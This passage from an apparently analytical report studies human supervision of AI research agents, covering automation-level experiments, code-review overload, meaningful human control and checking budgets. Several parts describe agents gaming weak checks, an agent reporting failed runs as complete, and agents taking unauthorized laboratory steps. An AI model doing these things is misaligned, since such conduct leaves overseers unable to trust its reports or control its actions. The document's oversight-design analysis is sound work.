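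None of the scales in this section would distinguish the two laboratories by level alone. Even Feng and colleagues' roles describe only what the user may do, and permission to correct a result doesn't help much if the material needed to do so is gone. Ding and colleagues' accountability axis might reveal the missing answers, but only if the laboratory disclosed what it had kept.

A laboratory can fix this by writing a second entry beside each rating, for who can correct the work and how late they can do it cheaply. For the first laboratory, the record might look like this:

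| Task | Who does it, on Epoch AI's rubric | Who can correct it, and until when |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing and choosing hypotheses | 3: the agent proposes and the researcher picks | The researcher, until the agent starts the experiments |
| Writing the scoring code | 4: the agent writes it and the researcher approves it | The researcher, for as long as the answers exist |
| Starting the experiments | 5: the agent starts them under an approved plan | The researcher, while a run is still in progress and they are awake |
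| Drafting the report | 4: the agent drafts it and the researcher approves it | The researcher, until the laboratory sends it out |

The scoring code and the report are both rated 4, but they need different protection. The laboratory can fix the code later if it keeps the answers, so using a few gigabytes to store them may help more than another hour of review. The laboratory can't take back a report that other people have already used, so the researcher has to find the mistakes before the report is released.

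## How well people supervise as automation rises

Labelling a task "the researcher can correct it" assumes that the researcher will notice when something is wrong. Engineers and psychologists tested such assumptions long before research agents existed, mostly with simulated aircraft, air traffic and industrial plants. In a typical experiment, people work with an automated system until it fails, then have to work without it. More automation often left them less prepared for the failure, although the evidence from experienced professionals is thinner and less consistent.

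### When an automated adviser fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice using specialists' rules. When the system failed and people had to decide for themselves, they took longer, a sign of the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness.

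The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had while the system still worked. Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including fading skills, inattention and changes in the feedback people received. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People can follow a route they are given without working out where they are or what the alternatives are, which they would have to do to plan it themselves.

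If they are right, giving people more to read won't necessarily help them keep understanding the work. In the running example, a researcher who reads the agent's verdict on a hypothesis may understand the numbers behind it less well than one who sees the same numbers and works out the verdict themselves.

Other experiments from the same period had different results. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports the 1999 experiment with 30 people. Situation awareness tended to improve with more automation, and people also reported a higher workload. Their performance after a failure hardly depended on the level of automation.

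### Eighteen experiments together

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree increased if the machine worked at a higher level within one of the four functions or took over a later one, such as selecting a decision as well as analysing information.

Because the experiments measured such different things, the meta-analysis compared rankings. It ranked the conditions in each experiment once by degree of automation and once by result, then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. A tau of +1 means the two rankings match, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means no relation.

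| Measure | Experiments | Average tau as automation rose | How consistent the results were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | Better in 12, unchanged in three, worse in one |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in six, unchanged in four, higher in two |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower in five, unchanged in four, higher in two |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in five, unchanged or better in four |

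The averages fit the trade-off that Wickens defends, in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The benefit is better established than the costs, and the workload result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The figures also don't show how large any effect was. Conditions received different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant, so a delay of one second and a delay of one minute could produce the same tau. Small experiments often miss real differences, which this method would count as ties.

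The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that selects a decision. In these, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The meta-analysis suggests that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, because they have to think about what is happening and what each option would do. Automation that selects the decision takes over some or all of this thinking, which people still do when a machine only analyses information.

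This is the most useful result for someone designing a research agent, but the evidence for the −0.90 is weak. Only two of the six experiments have a figure for performance after a failure, and the same three researchers ran both. The explanation is plausible, but the number could easily change with a few more experiments.

An experiment with a simulated weapons task gives it some indirect support. In the partial-automation condition of *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. Fast responses show that the pilots were paying attention, but not that they would have noticed a wrongly identified target.

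In the automation profile for the running example, the researcher picks the hypotheses, settles the plan and decides the verdicts. One reason is the harm a bad decision could do. The second, from the meta-analysis, is that a researcher who chose the hypotheses should be better able to tell later when the results don't fit them.

### Complacency, automation bias and lost practice

People may stop checking a machine because they have learned from experience to trust it, rather than because they are lazy. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs contain a serious mistake. A researcher who carefully checks 20 runs has an 82% chance of finding no serious mistakes. After a few such results, checking seems pointless, even though a project with 300 runs would contain about three serious mistakes.

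A more reliable agent makes this worse. If 0.1% of runs contain a serious mistake, a researcher who checks 20 runs has a 98% chance of finding none. The researcher gets almost no practice at recognizing mistakes and has little reason to expect one.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can lead to errors of commission, where someone acts on bad advice, such as a researcher accepting a wrong verdict. It can also lead to errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, such as a researcher overlooking 40 missing runs because the agent's summary doesn't mention them.

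Seeing the machine's answer first can influence a person's judgment, an effect called anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) includes it among the biases that weaken oversight of AI agents. A researcher who reads "the training worked" before looking at the data may take an ambiguous result as confirmation.

Complacency and bias affect how people use their skills, but automation can also wear down the skills themselves, as Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. A machine takes over the ordinary work and leaves people with the cases it can't handle. These tend to be the hardest cases, and people face them after losing the regular practice that would have prepared them.

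In a research project, the agent might run 299 ordinary experiments and ask for help with one whose results make no sense. A researcher who had run many such experiments might recognize the pattern of a damaged data file, but one who has spent a year approving plans may not know what a normal run looks like. Chan and colleagues expect a similar loss in automated AI research, where less hands-on work could deprive researchers of the detailed knowledge of systems and code they need to find errors.

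Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, including studies of declining vigilance and critical thinking among AI users. It makes a good case for worrying about long-term use, but it doesn't measure how quickly an agent's supervisor gets worse at supervising.

### The nuclear operators

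The main challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study how people operate complex plants. Their doubts grew over many experiments, and their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists simulator studies of automation going back to 1997.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning first object that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. Two used military personnel who were not doing their own jobs, or whose expertise only partly matched the task. The other two used air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Much of the pattern therefore comes from people who had learned a laboratory task in a few hours.

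Jamieson and Skraaning added their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators to the results of these four experiments. The operators worked on complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room, with four levels of automation for carrying out procedures.

| Participants | Routine performance as automation rose | Situation awareness | Performance after a failure |
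|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, planning drone routes | Worse (−0.82) | No effect | No figure |
| Military personnel, on a futuristic task | No effect | No effect | No figure |
| Air traffic controllers | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Airline pilots | Better (+1) | No figure | No figure |
| Licensed nuclear operators | No effect | Better (+1) | No figure |

The nuclear operators' awareness rose with automation. This effect was large and the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Their routine performance and workload didn't change. Only the pilots showed the expected improvement in routine performance.

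These results cast serious doubt on using the level of automation alone to predict how professionals will behave. They are weaker evidence against the claim about failures, because only the experiment with air traffic controllers has an entry in the last column. One result of "no effect" can't show that experience protects people when automation breaks down.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, presented a full-scope simulator study with expert operators as a test of the lumberjack effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who include three of the meta-analysis's four authors, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accept in the title that the degree of automation (DOA) had no effect in the study, but argue that the study's simulation, measures and results can't support such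 a broad conclusion.

The two sides also disagree about why the laboratory and the control room differ. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the concept of levels is faulty. A nuclear plant combines many automatic controllers, protections and programs, so a single level of automation may not describe anything an operator experiences. They cite a report for the US aviation regulator about airlines that gave up rigid definitions of levels, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that can't be ranked in a simple order. They think adding detail to the same models won't improve the predictions.

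The meta-analysis found no sign that experts responded differently, but it had only three experiments with experts, so it could easily have missed a difference. In an experiment with emergency procedures for a nuclear plant, Tao (2021) found that a high level of automation went with good performance and a lower workload, but reduced the operator's awareness.

Both sides could be partly right. Automation that carries out a procedure may free an experienced operator to think about the whole plant, while automation that makes a novice's choices may remove the novice's only reason to think about it. If so, the effect of a level of automation depends on what people do with the attention it frees. None of these experiments settles whether this explains the difference.

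Researchers' awareness of what their agents are doing may fall as automation rises, but it won't necessarily. A laboratory would therefore do better to measure how well its own researchers follow the work than to infer it from the level of automation.

### Reviewing what AI agents produce

The best long-term evidence about AI comes from code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the main code.

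Developers active for at least three months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounted for only part of this increase. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised a developer's output by about 46%, after allowing for changes that affected the whole company each month. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

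| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that about nine times as many pull requests went through without any human review. The number with a written human comment grew by roughly two-thirds, mostly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have a fixed capacity for careful review and to handle the rest with quick approvals.

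A reviewer who approves code without commenting may have read it and found nothing to change. Reviewers also didn't simply approve whatever AI wrote. Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion.

Most surprisingly, quality didn't visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The company may have been reviewing many changes that didn't need it, or the mistakes may not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain, and can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They also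 studied a single company with an unusually large budget for AI tools.

The study doesn't record how many mistakes reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. They use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight AI research needs and what it gets. Automation could narrow this gap by giving people more time to review and by producing detailed logs, or widen it by producing more work than they can follow. At the company He and colleagues studied, evidently not all of the time AI saved went into review.

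The evidence is better on how supervisors might miss mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers took shortcuts when overseeing coding agents, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's parts). Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", where people who face repeated permission requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

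Relying on unit tests as a shortcut can fail badly. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 alterations to working programs, each of which changed documented behavior but still passed the existing tests. An alteration might replace a rule that accepts only exact answers with one that accepts answers of similar meaning. The program would run normally and produce a score, but the score would measure something else.

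The eight models that Sun and colleagues tested on coding sessions also had trouble here, and none scored above 0.73 out of 1 on any measure. People might do better or worse, but even an experienced researcher who relies on the same tests would get no warning from them.

Poor oversight could also affect the agents. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, so a tired reviewer's approval may count as evidence of good work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training could then favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval more likely. They present this feedback loop as a possibility, and it wouldn't arise if a laboratory kept its researchers' approvals out of training.

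Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen. This reply is stronger for an agent that is changing files than for one that has finished a report, which a researcher can set aside and judge later. But people adapt by finding out when they were wrong, and in research they often don't find out.

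### From control rooms to research

In the 2014 meta-analysis, a failure meant that the automation broke down completely and people had to do its job by hand. These failures were obvious, and the analysis looked at how well people coped with them. Real failures in aircraft and power plants can be harder to notice, for instance when an automatic system acts on a faulty sensor, but the aircraft or plant usually starts to behave wrongly before long.

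A research agent can fail without anything going visibly wrong. Suppose the original model in the running example says "you're right" to 400 out of 1,000 false claims. After the training, it says "you're right" to 150 and "you may have a point" to another 250. If the scoring code counts only "you're right" as agreement, the report will show that agreement fell from 40% to 15%. If "you may have a point" also counts, agreement stayed at 40% and the training only softened the wording.

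This mistake would look like a success because the laboratory wanted the training to work, the drop is large, and no run crashed. A researcher checking for errors would probably start with the disappointing results and might never re-examine this one.

Endsley and Kiris found that people make decisions slowly after automation fails, but this matters less in research, where decisions are rarely urgent. If an agent stops halfway through a project, the researcher can spend a day reading the logs before continuing. The danger is that the researcher may not realize the logs need reading.

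Delayed feedback makes complacency harder to correct. If an autopilot drifts off course, the pilot may find out within minutes and trust it less next time. But a researcher who accepts a false finding may not find out for a year, if ever, and until then the approval looks like a good decision. Ten projects without a known mistake could mean that the agent is reliable or that nobody has repeated the experiments.

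The explanation based on active choice probably applies to research better than the numbers do, because it concerns how people come to understand a situation and doesn't depend on flying an aircraft. It would predict that researchers who work out their own verdicts follow a project better than those who receive verdicts from an agent. But navigators and controllers usually choose among a few known actions. A researcher may have to think of an explanation that nobody has listed, and taking part in the choice might not be enough for that.

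Making the agent's work more visible may also help less than expected. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports that operators benefited when individual automatic components in a plant showed what they were doing. The same benefits did not appear in a third experiment, where the automation carried out procedures itself. A research agent is more like the automation in that third experiment, because it carries out long sequences of steps. A running commentary on all 300 of the agent's experiments could therefore give the researcher more to read without helping them tell which results to doubt.

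The nuclear operators' results are the hardest to apply to researchers supervising AI agents. Licensed operators train for failures in simulators, follow written procedures and work in crews, and any of these might help them stay aware as automation rises. Few researchers have practised responding to an agent that reports a false finding. A laboratory could copy some of the operators' training, but practising only with crashed runs would prepare researchers for failures they are already likely to notice.

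## What makes control meaningful at a given level

Even a well-trained and attentive researcher has little control over an agent if they can't tell sound work from faulty work, or can tell only when it is too late to matter. This suggests an argument about how much a laboratory can automate:

1. A person controls a stage only if they would step in when the work is unsound and leave it alone when it is sound.
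2. To do that, they need an independent check, meaning a test that doesn't rest on the agent's own account of its work, and they must be able to apply it in the time they have.
3. A late correction counts only if the laboratory can still undo the effects of the mistake.
4. The available checks, and the chances of undoing a mistake, differ between stages.

The highest level of automation a laboratory can justify therefore differs between stages of research, and it depends on more than the agent's skill.

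### Stepping in for the right reason

A researcher who approves every plan has no control in this sense, because they would have approved the bad plans too. Someone who rejects half the plans at random has no control either, so frequent rejections don't prove that a person was in control. A simple measure of control is the percentage of faulty plans a person rejects minus the percentage of sound plans they reject. Rejecting 90% of the faulty plans and 10% of the sound ones gives 80 percentage points, while approving everything and rejecting at random both give zero.

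*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses a similar test, taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Roughly, a person knows something only if they would have believed otherwise had it been false. One of the paper's examples is a program that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

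Researchers can make the same mistake by trusting tidy reports. If faulty runs usually produce messy reports, this trust will be justified most of the time. But scoring code that ignores "you may have a point" produces a very tidy report, so the researcher would approve it despite the error.

### Checking in the time available

Suppose comparing one run's settings with the plan takes six minutes. Checking all 300 runs in the running example would take 30 hours, but the researcher has only 10. They can check at most 100 runs, even if they spend no time on the hypotheses or the report. If 15 of the 300 runs are faulty, perhaps because they load the wrong data file, a random sample of 100 would include about five of them.

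The table shows what happens under different rules, assuming that a check always reveals the fault.

| Rule | Runs checked in 48 hours | Faulty runs stopped | Faulty runs that get through | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, and the agent waits | 100 | 5 | 0 | 200 runs are still waiting |
| Approval, with a yes to everything unread | 100 | 5 | 10 | The log shows 295 approvals, 200 of them for unread runs |
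| Veto within 30 minutes | About 62 | 3 | 12 | The researcher is idle for nearly four of the 10 hours |
| Veto within 24 hours | 100 | 5 | 10 | Each unread run starts a day late |

Approval either delays the project or becomes a rubber stamp. If the agent waits for approval and the researcher can spare 10 hours every two days, the project takes six days instead of two. If the researcher approves the remaining runs without reviewing them, the project finishes on time, but those approvals no longer depend on whether the runs are sound. The code reviewers described earlier mostly responded to a similar overload by approving quickly.

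Failures are harder to notice with a veto, because runs the researcher hasn't read start anyway. If the researcher has only 30 minutes to veto a run, they can check only those the agent announces during their working hours. A longer limit lets them use all 10 hours of their reading time, but extending it further doesn't help because they have no reading time left.

A researcher who reads a third of the runs has about a 99.8% chance of finding at least one of the 15 faulty ones, but less than a one in ten million chance of finding them all. If they find five, they can estimate that between about 2% and 10% of all the runs are faulty. They may also notice that all five loaded the same wrong file, and then search for every other run that used it. A sample is therefore a good basis for a decision about the whole batch, such as pausing it, but not for approving each of the 300 runs separately.

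The researcher could also let a program do the first round of checking. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a program that checks the outputs of scientific computing tasks. When its developers compared it with human judgments on 200 outputs, the program accepted two of the 100 invalid outputs and rejected two of the 100 valid ones.

An equally accurate program at the laboratory would flag about 20 of the 300 runs, including nearly all of the faulty ones. The researcher could examine the flagged runs in two hours. Because the accuracy estimates come from only 100 test cases of each kind, the true error rates could be as high as 7%. Even then, the program would flag about 34 runs and miss one faulty run on average, and the researcher would need less than three and a half hours.

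Such a program changes what the laboratory can safely delegate to the same agent. But it checks outputs after the runs finish, so the laboratory must be able to discard a bad run without much harm. It also can't measure whether a run was worth doing.

### When a late correction still counts

A bad run costs $20 to repeat, but the cost grows when later work depends on it. Suppose run 40 loads the wrong file, and the agent uses its result to choose the training settings for the remaining 260 runs. If the researcher finds the fault on the last day, repeating those later runs costs up to another $5,200.

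A check has to come before the agent uses the result. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* that adding an outside checker is not enough if the system can carry on regardless of what the checker finds. If a program only marks a run as faulty in a log nobody reads, the agent can still use the result. The program would have to block that use, which a laboratory could arrange without asking a researcher to approve each run.

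Some mistakes can't be undone by spending more money. If the agent keeps adjusting the training until the model does well on 1,000 test claims, its score on them no longer measures how well it handles claims it wasn't tuned on. The laboratory can write new test claims, but it can't make the old ones a valid test again. It also can't take back a report that others have used.

Anchoring, too, is easier to prevent than to undo. The researcher can simply record their own verdict before reading the agent's.

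### Why checks differ between stages

*Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) argues that safe autonomy depends on the verifier, meaning whatever can show that a claim is wrong. It considers the verifier's strength, cost and speed. A conference abstract for the paper calls this principle "verifier-matched autonomy". The paper applies it to four kinds of research.

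| Kind of research | What can settle a claim | Limits of the verifier | What people still need to do, or do usefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A proof assistant, which checks every step of a proof | Exact, but only after somebody has translated the claim into formal language | Choose conjectures and definitions, and judge whether a result is interesting |
| Work with code and existing data | Rerunning the analysis | Repeatable, but a program can run well on a shallow design | Frame the question, judge novelty and interpret errors |
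| Physical science with simulators or instruments | A simulation or a measurement | Often only a stand-in for the real claim | Choose objectives, handle safety and calibration, and release the final claims |
| Biology and medicine | New laboratory experiments or clinical studies | Slow, expensive and outside the agent's control | Approve protocols, choose interventions and release strong causal claims |

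The principle in this table applies to the stages of one project as well as to different fields, because each stage produces a different kind of claim. The running example involves code and data, so the researcher can rerun a program to confirm that the model said "you're right" to 150 claims, but this can't show that counting "you're right" was the correct way to measure agreement or that the research question was useful.

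Ding and colleagues found this pattern across the research process. Checks are strongest for coding and execution, where a program either works or doesn't and a number can be compared with a known value. They are weaker at the start and end of the process. Nobody yet knows whether a new hypothesis is true, so people or AI systems can only judge how new and plausible it seems. At the end, one language model often judges another's work. Citations in the write-up are easier to check in principle, but automatic citation checks are still unreliable.

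Judgments of new ideas can be misleading. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts rated an AI agent's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, without knowing which were which. When a follow-up study carried out both kinds of ideas, those that had been rated highly novel did not hold up.

Published systems often lack the records an outsider would need to check them. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with code, but only 38% included the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Likewise, only 38% reported any method for checking whether a result was new.

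Outside checks rarely guide the work either. Of the nine systems that feed results back into their next step, seven have the mechanical loops described earlier, and another's developers claimed a closed loop but released no evidence of how it worked. Only CAMEO, a materials platform built before language-model agents, used a physical measurement to choose each new experiment. ChatBattery, a newer system, came close, but its laboratory test only confirmed the final candidate, by which time a bad early result could already have misdirected the search.

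The one-in-nine figure comes from a sample that focused on computational research. Wang and colleagues looked more widely and found several newer systems with outside checks built in. In Robin, for example, laboratory assays must confirm a candidate drug before the system treats it as validated. This standard is looser than CAMEO's, where measurements determine which experiments are run, but it shows that language-model agents can work under outside checks when their developers build them in.

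### A better agent, a gamed check and a trusted colleague

An obvious objection is that a better agent needs less checking. The expected number of faulty runs that get through is

N × p × (1 − c),

where N is the number of runs, p is the share that are faulty, and c is the share of faulty runs that somebody catches in time. In the running example, this is 300 × 0.05 × 2/3 = 10. An agent that made a fifth as many mistakes would reduce it to two. Keeping the original agent and adding a program that catches 98% of faults would reduce it to 0.3.

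So a more skilled agent helps, but a good check can help more. The laboratory also needs checks to find out how skilled the agent is. Showing that fewer than 1% of the agent's runs are faulty takes about 300 checks that find no fault, or 30 hours, as with the unflagged transcripts earlier. After that, lighter checking would be reasonable for runs of the same kind.

An agent that does well on one task may not do well on another. Beneventano and colleagues cite a study of agents operating an atomic force microscope, an instrument that maps surfaces with a tiny probe. Agents that did well on materials science questions did not work reliably in the laboratory, and they took unauthorized steps after the wording of their instructions changed.

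Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives a more favorable example, in which an agent chose better than an expert. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and the company's Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is a company's account of one small comparison. Even if it is accurate, the laboratory still had to test all five drugs to find the two that worked.

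Google DeepMind expects this shortage of testing to get worse in most fields, because agents produce ideas quickly while tests still take time, for example to grow cells. The problem is milder in mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof, but people may not be able to read proofs as fast as AI systems produce them.

Better agents could make some mistakes harder to notice. Beneventano and colleagues use the term "closure failure" for a paper that makes a question look settled before the evidence settles it. They warn that the problem could get worse if AI systems get better at writing faster than the checks on their claims improve.

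Another objection is that an agent can game its checks, even without intending to deceive anyone. For example, if it keeps whichever version of the training produces the fewest "you're right" answers, it may end up with a model that says "you may have a point" instead. Wang and colleagues describe this as Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops tracking what people care about once it becomes the target. The problem gets worse when the agent also uses the same score to choose what to try next.

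A second AI system might not help much if it resembles the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. Together they miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same faults. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of the 21 systems they audited relied on this sort of internal validation, such as self-review or review by a closely related model.

Beneventano and colleagues also distinguish criticism from verification. An AI reviewer can flag a claim that looks unsupported, but it can't establish from the text alone whether the experiment ran correctly. Proof assistants are harder to game, though they will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem if someone has translated the claim badly.

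The agent might game a weak check, which is a good reason to use a lower level of automation where no stronger check is available. This doesn't refute the argument, because a check that the agent can game isn't very independent. The laboratory could improve the check by hiding some test claims from the agent and having the researcher read the model's answers to them.

The objection about human colleagues is harder to dismiss: the head of a laboratory doesn't normally rerun a colleague's experiments, so it may seem unfair to demand more from an agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* replies that people can check each other's understanding. A manager can ask whether a colleague sees why something matters and correct a misunderstanding in conversation. Colleagues also learn the purpose of the work through training and experience. A conversation with an AI agent isn't guaranteed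 to change how it behaves afterwards.

This reply explains why a laboratory might trust a colleague to pursue the right goal. It is less convincing about ordinary errors, since a colleague who fully understands the project can still load the wrong file. For those errors, the pace of work matters more. A person might take months to run 300 experiments and discuss them at weekly meetings, which gives others many chances to notice a problem. They have fewer chances when the agent finishes the same experiments in 48 hours.

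Checking every run is too strict a standard for meaningful control. A laboratory can reasonably trust an agent's routine runs after checking a sample, much as it trusts a colleague with a good record, but it still needs some way to find out when that trust is misplaced.

### Control with nobody in the loop

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is a more serious challenge to any rule stated in levels. They set two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant facts and human reasons, so that it would behave differently if these were different. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

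Neither condition requires a person to be present when the system acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a proposal that a weapon can remain under human control with no operator involved in the attack, if commanders followed proper targeting procedures before deploying it. They agree that control doesn't require a person to be close to the action in time or space, but doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough. They also argue that being in the loop isn't enough, because a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on isn't really controlling anything.

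*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) similarly holds that a lot of automation can coexist with a lot of human control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds that a person may influence a system indirectly, through the choices of designers or legislators.

If this is right, a rule such as "research agents must stay at level 5 or below" is badly designed, because staying within that limit doesn't guarantee meaningful control and isn't always necessary for it. The rule would let a researcher approve 200 runs without reading them, but forbid an agent from starting cheap runs on its own even under a sound plan and a reliable check.

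A laboratory can't establish that its agent meets the tracking condition by observing its behavior under only one set of instructions. It could give the agent the same project twice, changing one of the reasons it gives for the work. In one version, it would explain that it cares whether the model gives in, however politely. If the agent writes the same scoring code both times, and that code counts only the phrase "you're right", the agent isn't responding to that reason.

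The test should cover the broad purpose as well as the immediate instructions. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio) applies the tracking condition to cars that can switch between human and automatic driving. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* explains the distinction with a car that brakes and merges correctly but ignores the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A research agent might likewise test false claims exactly as instructed but never consider whether the model now backs down when it was right.

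The tracing condition can fail even when everybody is competent. Suppose the agent's developers know that it sometimes reports failed runs as complete, but assume that each laboratory will check. The researcher accepts responsibility for the results but doesn't know about the false reports. The condition fails because no single person both understands the weakness and accepts responsibility for the results. Telling the researcher about the weakness would help more than moving the agent to a lower level of automation.

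Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while it serves bad goals, which limits how well their account applies to research. A researcher who wants a flattering result might knowingly use an agent that drops unfavorable runs. The agent would respond to the researcher's reasons, and the researcher would plainly be responsible. But the researcher would still fail the test at the start of this section, because they step in when they dislike a result rather than when it is unsound.

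Rules stated in levels can meet the challenge if they include the conditions that justify the level. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* recommends that people set limits before an agent starts, including when it must hand a decision back. For example, the laboratory could let its agent start runs at level 8 as long as the checking program is working, the scoring code is locked and the computing system saves every answer. If any of these conditions failed, the agent would return to level 5 and wait for the researcher.

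## Levels for choosing hypotheses and designing experiments

Rerunning a program can't show whether a hypothesis was worth testing, and a flaw in an experiment's design can go undetected in every later check. These are reasons to keep people involved in choosing hypotheses and designing experiments. But agents have recently done very well at parts of both stages, so the right level of automation depends on which decisions they take over.

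Choosing a hypothesis involves generating candidates, ranking them and committing resources to some of them. In the running example, the agent generates 40 hypotheses. A bad hypothesis does little harm while it is only on the list. Ranking the list badly can cause a good hypothesis to be overlooked, and committing to a weak one uses computing time and attention that could have gone to a better one.

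### Ideas before and after the experiments

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 experts to write one idea each for research on prompting, which means wording instructions for language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which ones the AI had written. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference between their overall scores, 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas, was not statistically significant.

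The experts may have had better ideas than the ones they submitted. Most of them thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in only the top 43% of their own past ideas.

A good proposal can also fail in practice. In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out. Expert reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

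| Average score | 24 AI ideas, before | 24 AI ideas, after | 19 human ideas, before | 19 human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects the final differences weren't statistically significant. The follow-up therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but not that those ideas were worse than the human ones.

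Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it did. Scores for the proposals and the finished projects were mostly only weakly correlated. For the AI ideas, the excitement scores had a moderate negative correlation, meaning that proposals rated more exciting tended to get lower excitement scores once the projects were finished.

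Human selection has this problem too. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers of the original proposals into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas belonged at the top or the bottom only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best AI judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time. Having a person rather than an AI choose from a list of proposals may therefore improve selection only slightly.

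The agent generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct.

### What later tests found

Those ideas came from a 2024 model, but later tests have also found weaknesses in how AI systems choose ideas. *HindSight* (2026) compares 200 AI-generated ideas with papers that researchers later published. Ideas that an AI judge rated as more novel were less likely to match a real paper (correlation −0.29).

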